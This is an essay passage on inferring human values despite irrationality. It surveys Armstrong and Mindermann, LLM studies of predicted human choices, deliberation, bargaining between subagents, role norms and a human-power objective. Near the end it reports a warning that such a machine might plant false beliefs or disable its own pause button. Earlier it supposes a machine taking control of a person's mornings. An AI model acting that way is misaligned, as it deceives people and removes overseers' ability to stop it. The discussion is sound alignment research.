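In 2019 Stuart Armstrong proposed a more ambitious programme, which constructs a person's preferences from many partial ones. A partial preference is a comparison she makes in her own mental model of a situation. For example, she might picture a wet road at six and think that staying in bed would be better. Designers would collect these comparisons, put them on a common scale and combine them into one utility function. Where comparisons conflicted, the designers would follow her preferences about her own preferences if they could, and default rules otherwise. The designers would still choose the default rules, but anyone could inspect them.

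A goal can be unsafe to pursue even when it is stated openly, as Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix. By their definition, a machine overrides a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour has high regret by that function. Manipulative advertising fits this definition well, but so does leaving an imperfect person alone, because her ordinary mistakes also produce regret and the definition has no neutral starting point. A machine that accepted running as the woman's goal would therefore score higher if it took control of her mornings than if it only rang a bell.

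Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism does not yet include self-determination or mental integrity. Designers could add a rule against taking control, but that would be another normative assumption. The list of such assumptions may grow long, but critics can dispute a published list more easily than an 85% figure buried in an error model.

### Learning the assumptions from what people say

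People have written a great many judgements about slips, lapses and regrets, and a language model trained on their writing might have learned the assumptions behind those judgements. A designer could describe the woman's week to the model, ask which of her acts were mistakes, and use the answers instead of a handwritten error model.

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked large language models to predict people's choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. The rational standard was expected value, the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. Across 9,831 problems, people's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with this standard. GPT-4o's predictions, when it reasoned step by step, had a correlation of 0.94 with the standard but only 0.61 with people's choices. When the researchers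 asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers became less rational and closer to people's actual choices.

In the second test, the models inferred what a person liked from the set of objects that person had chosen. Over 47 such observations, GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with those of human participants. People also tend to interpret each other's choices as more rational than they are, so the models and the participants made the same inaccurate assumption.

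A language model can apparently learn how people judge one another, as the designer wanted. But if people read too much purpose into behaviour, the model will too, and it will treat some mistakes as evidence of what a person wants.

Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024. Most newer studies examine the choices that models make themselves, which is only indirect evidence of how they judge people, because a model can choose rationally and still predict that people will not. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models that reason before answering follow the norms of rational choice more closely than those that don't. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that the leading reasoning models choose between gambles almost as a rational maximiser would. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) tested prediction directly and reports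 up to 75% agreement with people's responses, but the models exaggerated bias when told to simulate it.

Reproducing the outcome of a bias is also easier than reproducing its cause. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 language models choose between standard and premium versions of products. The setting suggested either a treat or a routine purchase; for example, the buyer paid with a gift card or from a current account. On average, the models chose the premium version more than twice as often when the setting suggested a treat, and people's choices shift in the same direction. The theory being tested was that people do this because a treat makes them care more about quality and less about price. Only 26% of the combinations of model and setting showed both changes. A model that reproduces only the outcome may not show which step in a person's thinking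 went wrong.

*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) suggests that language models copy human biases even from texts that describe the behaviour as biased. If so, scientific papers on bias may make models more biased. This would be a difficulty for a proposal that relies on such descriptions, though a model that copies a bias may still name it correctly when asked.

Even with a better model, written judgements would favour the subagent that explains a person's conduct, as answers to an assistant's questions do. The woman's resting subagent, for example, would be underrepresented because it writes almost nothing at six in the morning. Armstrong and Mindermann add that any judgement of someone's rationality carries information about the judge, including their culture, personality and recent history. A model trained on such judgements therefore learns the standard of whoever wrote most of the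 text.

Designers could correct for this by collecting judgements from more cultures and at more times of day, and they could also check the judgements for consistency. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest combining language models with formal systems of argument. Such a system starts from people's judgements, records which arguments count against which others, and works out which sets of arguments someone could hold together and defend. There may be several such sets, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think keeping all of them may be crucial to avoiding dogmatism. In the alarm example, one set might count the lie-in as a mistake, while another might count the run as one. Keeping both would represent the disagreement fairly, but an assistant would still need another way to decide what to do at six.

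### Looking inside the person

A wish that never affects what a person does or says leaves no trace in her policy. For example, an agent could have two desires but be built so that only one can influence its actions or speech. People may be a milder case, since they stop themselves from acting on some wishes and even from mentioning them. If the blocked desire is real, its traces must be in the brain, so researchers would have to look for them there.

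The inner workings of a decision can also distinguish between goals that lead to the same act. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls, which ends the hand, and the winner takes the money. She may have called because she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may have called because she wants to lose this hand to charm Bob, and has concluded from his confidence that he will win.

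We could settle the matter if we could read her decision procedure. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is *below* one half.

The procedure is easy to read when it is a computer program with a variable accurately labelled "probability of winning". A brain has no such labels, so a scientist has to decide which pattern of activity stands for Alice's chance of winning, normally by comparing brain activity with her circumstances, actions and reports. Armstrong and Mindermann recognise this as the old problem of symbol grounding, or how symbols inside a system get their meaning. Brain data could in principle do better than behaviour, but interpreting them still requires assumptions. These may be fairly weak, such as that people who burn their hands are in pain. Signals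 identified in such clear cases could then help scientists interpret harder ones.

Finding a blocked desire does not establish what an assistant should do about it. The woman may have an urge to shout at her manager and be glad that she never acts on it. A brain scan would look the same whether someone described the urge as a suppressed value or the suppression as self-control. To learn what she would do without the block, scientists would also have to predict how a differently wired person would behave, and she might not regard that person as herself. Inspecting her brain can add candidates for her goal, but scientists would still need a standard for choosing among them.

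### Letting the person think it through

Christiano's alternative to searching for a hidden goal is to use a model of how a person behaves to guide a process of deliberation, and to define what she values by where that process leads. A simple version has three steps:

1. A program learns to predict what the woman would do and say in any situation.
2. It simulates her thinking about a question for a long time, with whatever information and advice she asks for.
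3. It treats her conclusion as what she values.

The program never has to label any of her past acts as mistakes. If switching off the alarm was a lapse, the simulated woman can say so herself. But the proposal needs very accurate predictions, and Liu and colleagues' results give reason for caution, because if a program assumes that people reason more rationally than they do, its simulated woman may reach conclusions that the real one would not.

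Somebody also has to choose the conditions in which she deliberates, and these affect which subagent directs the process. If she is rested and in a warm room, she is in much the same position as when she sets the alarm, and her resting subagent has little influence except through her memories of being tired. In a cold bedroom at six, she might end the deliberation after a minute and go back to sleep. If she chooses the conditions herself, somebody still has to decide when to ask her.

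Long deliberation may also change her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant could aim for the preferences a person would have if she were better informed. This works when her preferences change because she learns something. But people also change through drift, by deliberately taking up a new way of life, or by adapting to an oppressive or addictive environment, and then their new preferences are no better informed than the old ones. If the simulated woman spent ten years reading about endurance sport and came to love it, it would be unclear whether she had discovered what the real woman values or had become someone else.

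A supporter could reply that people agree more easily on good conditions for thinking than on good conclusions. Hardly anyone objects to enough sleep, accurate information and freedom from pressure. Designers could also simulate the woman as she is at nine in the evening and at six in the morning, and let the two versions exchange arguments. This would let the resting subagent argue its own case. If the two still disagreed after hearing all the arguments, they would have to negotiate.

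### Letting the subagents bargain

The mathematician John Nash introduced a standard economic method for dividing the gains from an agreement in 1950. It takes what each side would get if the talks failed as a baseline, then selects the arrangement with the largest product of the two sides' gains over that baseline. If one side has more bargaining power, its gain counts for more in the product.

To apply this to the alarm, we can use the values from the earlier example. Each run is worth 2 to the planning subagent and −0.8 to the resting subagent, and sleep is worth 0 to both. Suppose they negotiate over the number of runs in a week, k, and the woman sleeps on the other mornings. They choose k to maximise

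(2k − d₁)ʷ × (−0.8k − d₂)

where d₁ and d₂ are what the planning and resting subagents get without an agreement, and neither may end up worse off than that. The number w is the planning subagent's bargaining power relative to the resting subagent's. A morning awake with the phone is worth −1 to the planning subagent and −0.5 to the resting one.

| What she does each week if they fail to agree | Runs agreed with equal power (w = 1) | Runs agreed if the planning subagent has twice the power (w = 2) |
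|---|---|---|
| Lies awake with her phone every morning | 0 | 2 |
| Runs twice and lies awake with her phone five times | 2 | 3 |
| Sleeps every morning | 0 | 0 |
| Runs every morning | 7 | 7 |

Her desires are the same in every row, but the agreed number of runs ranges from zero to seven. In the last two rows, one subagent already gets everything it wants without an agreement, so it has no reason to concede anything. In the first row with equal power, both subagents gain so much from her putting the phone away that the agreement includes no runs, though one run would be almost as good by this measure.

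The method has an advantage over adding up values because it does not need a common unit. Multiplying all the resting subagent's values by ten leaves the table unchanged. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that supports adding up. If a machine and all the people it serves obey the axioms of expected utility theory, and the machine prefers whatever they all prefer, then it must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. If we treat the subagents as the people and give the resting subagent's values a weight of v, each run adds 2 − 0.8v to the sum. The woman should then run every day if v is below 2.5 and never if it is above, so a compromise of two or three runs is never the single best answer.

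In bargaining, however, a subagent can gain an advantage by making failure to agree more painful for the other. Suppose the planning subagent can produce enough guilt to double the resting subagent's loss on mornings with the phone, from 0.5 to 1. With equal power, the agreement in the first row then rises from no runs to three. The protectors that left Eric exhausted and depressed would likewise have a strong bargaining position. A designer could rule out such threats by fixing the no-agreement outcome in advance, perhaps as an ordinary week from before the conflict began, but that choice would determine much of the result.

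The designer also has to decide which subagents to include. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour agreement between people over adding up their preferences, partly because it respects people as individuals. A subagent has a weaker claim to that respect. An addict's craving, for example, might do very well in the bargaining, but few addicts would want it included. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that treating a person as a collection of moments ignores the practical unity that makes them a person.

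### Guarding against the worst outcomes

An assistant could model human limitations only where a mistake would be catastrophic or would take control away from people, so it may not need to know whether the woman should run. Designers would list the kinds of action that people could not reverse, then ask what might lead somebody to approve one by mistake. A user might overlook a consequence buried in a long plan, for example, or trust a misleading summary. The assistant would have to point out such consequences plainly and wait for an answer.

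Aiming only to avoid disaster requires a far smaller error model. Conflict between a person's subagents also matters less, because nearly all of them want to avoid disaster. This standard is still a normative assumption, but hardly anyone rejects it.

The proposal's main weakness is that a disaster may not depend on any single decision. People could hand over control through thousands of small choices, each harmless on its own, and a check on drastic actions would never stop them. A defender could fairly answer that some protection is better than none and that slower harms need other safeguards, but the proposal still doesn't address small choices like the ones the woman makes at six every morning.

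### Following the norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should aim to follow norms suited to its role rather than satisfy a person's preferences. For a general-purpose assistant, this means following the ideal of a good assistant. They think developers already do something like this without describing it that way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the people who compare answers usually judge how helpful, harmless or truthful each answer is, rather than report what they want for themselves. Their judgements are evidence about a standard for answers, so the fitted reward function need not describe anybody's desires.

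They still accept reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a journey, where people are usually willing to trade cost against quality, or time against comfort, and a single score can represent those trade-offs. A single score becomes unsuitable when an assistant helps someone across many parts of her life over a long period.

A good assistant, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe it, does not assume it knows what a person wants, and it is careful about applying preferences from one situation to another. When options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice and stays neutral, without claiming to know which is better. It lets the person's values develop without manipulating them, and it may refuse to help the person harm others. Developers could train a system to meet these standards using people's judgements of good assistance.

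Norms can still contain the conflict they were meant to avoid. "Respect her autonomy" could mean following either the woman's earlier request for a wake-up call or her present request for quiet. But roles often come with conventions for such cases. A hotel receptionist rings once at the requested time and accepts "leave me alone" as an answer, whereas a personal trainer is expected to argue. Neither needs a theory of which wish is the person's real one. The woman could choose which kind of assistant she wants, and she would know in advance from its norms how it would treat her at six.

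This proposal seems the most practical for everyday conflicts. Somebody still has to choose a standard when writing the conventions, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate and agree on them. The woman also chooses her assistant at a particular moment, probably not at six. But people can debate a convention in public and change it without first settling what she really wants.

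### Keeping options open

Robert Sugden, a critic of the inner rational agent, argues for judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people for mutually beneficial exchange, as Collins (2018) explains in the review *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*. Sugden defines opportunity without reference to preferences, so it does not matter if people's preferences are inconsistent. In one of his examples, Jane resolves at New Year to drink less and later has an extra glass of wine in a restaurant. Sugden sees no need to call this a mistake. He describes it as a change of mind, in which she weighed the same considerations again and struck a different balance.

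Sugden accepts that people can choose worse when they have more options, as with long menus of pension or insurance plans, and that some firms deliberately make their prices confusing. Collins reports that Sugden's remedies leave the options in place, such as rules requiring clear prices, calorie counts on menus and cooling-off periods after hurried sales. A calorie count has not failed if people read it and order the same meal. But deciding that a price is confusing requires some knowledge of human attention, so this approach still needs a small part of a model of mistakes.

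Commitment devices are harder to fit in. The woman may want to buy an alarm clock that she cannot switch off at six in the morning. Selling it to her gives her another option in the evening but removes one in the morning, so somebody has to decide which change counts.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, turn a similar idea into an objective for a machine. Their machine never guesses what a person wants. It considers a wide range of goals g that she might have and estimates, for each one, the probability V(g) that she would achieve it if she had it. Her power, in bits, is

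W = log₂ Σ V(g)ᶻ

where the sum runs over all the possible goals. The exponent z is above 1, so that reliable options count for more, and they set it to 2 in their experiment. Someone who can bring about either of two outcomes for certain has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

To estimate V(g), the machine needs a model of how people choose. Heitzig and Potham assume that a person acts from habit with some probability and otherwise follows the noisy-choice model. The same kind of planning rule put the woman on autopilot on 85% of mornings, but here it is used to estimate how likely she is to achieve each goal. Suppose that on the other 15% of mornings she reliably does what she wants. If her goal is to sleep, she achieves it with probability 1, and if it is to run, with probability 0.15.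 Her power over her mornings is log₂(1 + 0.15²), or about 0.03 bits. If moving the clock across the room breaks the habit, she achieves either goal for certain and has 1 bit. The machine would therefore suggest moving the clock, without judging whether she should run.

The model of choice also limits how many options the machine offers. If each option serves a different goal, the best number is roughly

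(e^λ − 1)/(z − 1)

where λ is the rationality coefficient. With z = 2, that is about 6 options for someone with a λ of 2 and 19 for someone with a λ of 3. Beyond that point, the extra errors cost more power than the extra options add. This is a neat answer to the problem of long menus, but it depends heavily on an estimate of λ.

Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a small simulated grid where a locked door separated a person from the place she wanted to reach. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, although it had no information about her goal.

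Heitzig and Potham also warn that the machine might give people false beliefs about one another if accurate beliefs would leave them less able to achieve their goals. It might even disable its own pause button if it judged itself to be very useful to people. To discourage the deception, Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for the gap between what people believe about each other and how they actually behave. They also call for independent attempts to make the whole approach fail.

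A wrong model of how people choose would also cause problems with this approach, and Heitzig and Potham warn that faulty training could produce convenient but inaccurate estimates of how people behave. If the woman is choosing to sleep but the machine attributes this to habit, it will move her clock unnecessarily, and she will have to cross a cold room to switch it off. She could still go back to bed, whereas a machine that had inferred from the same error that she wanted to run would have a reason to stop her from doing so.
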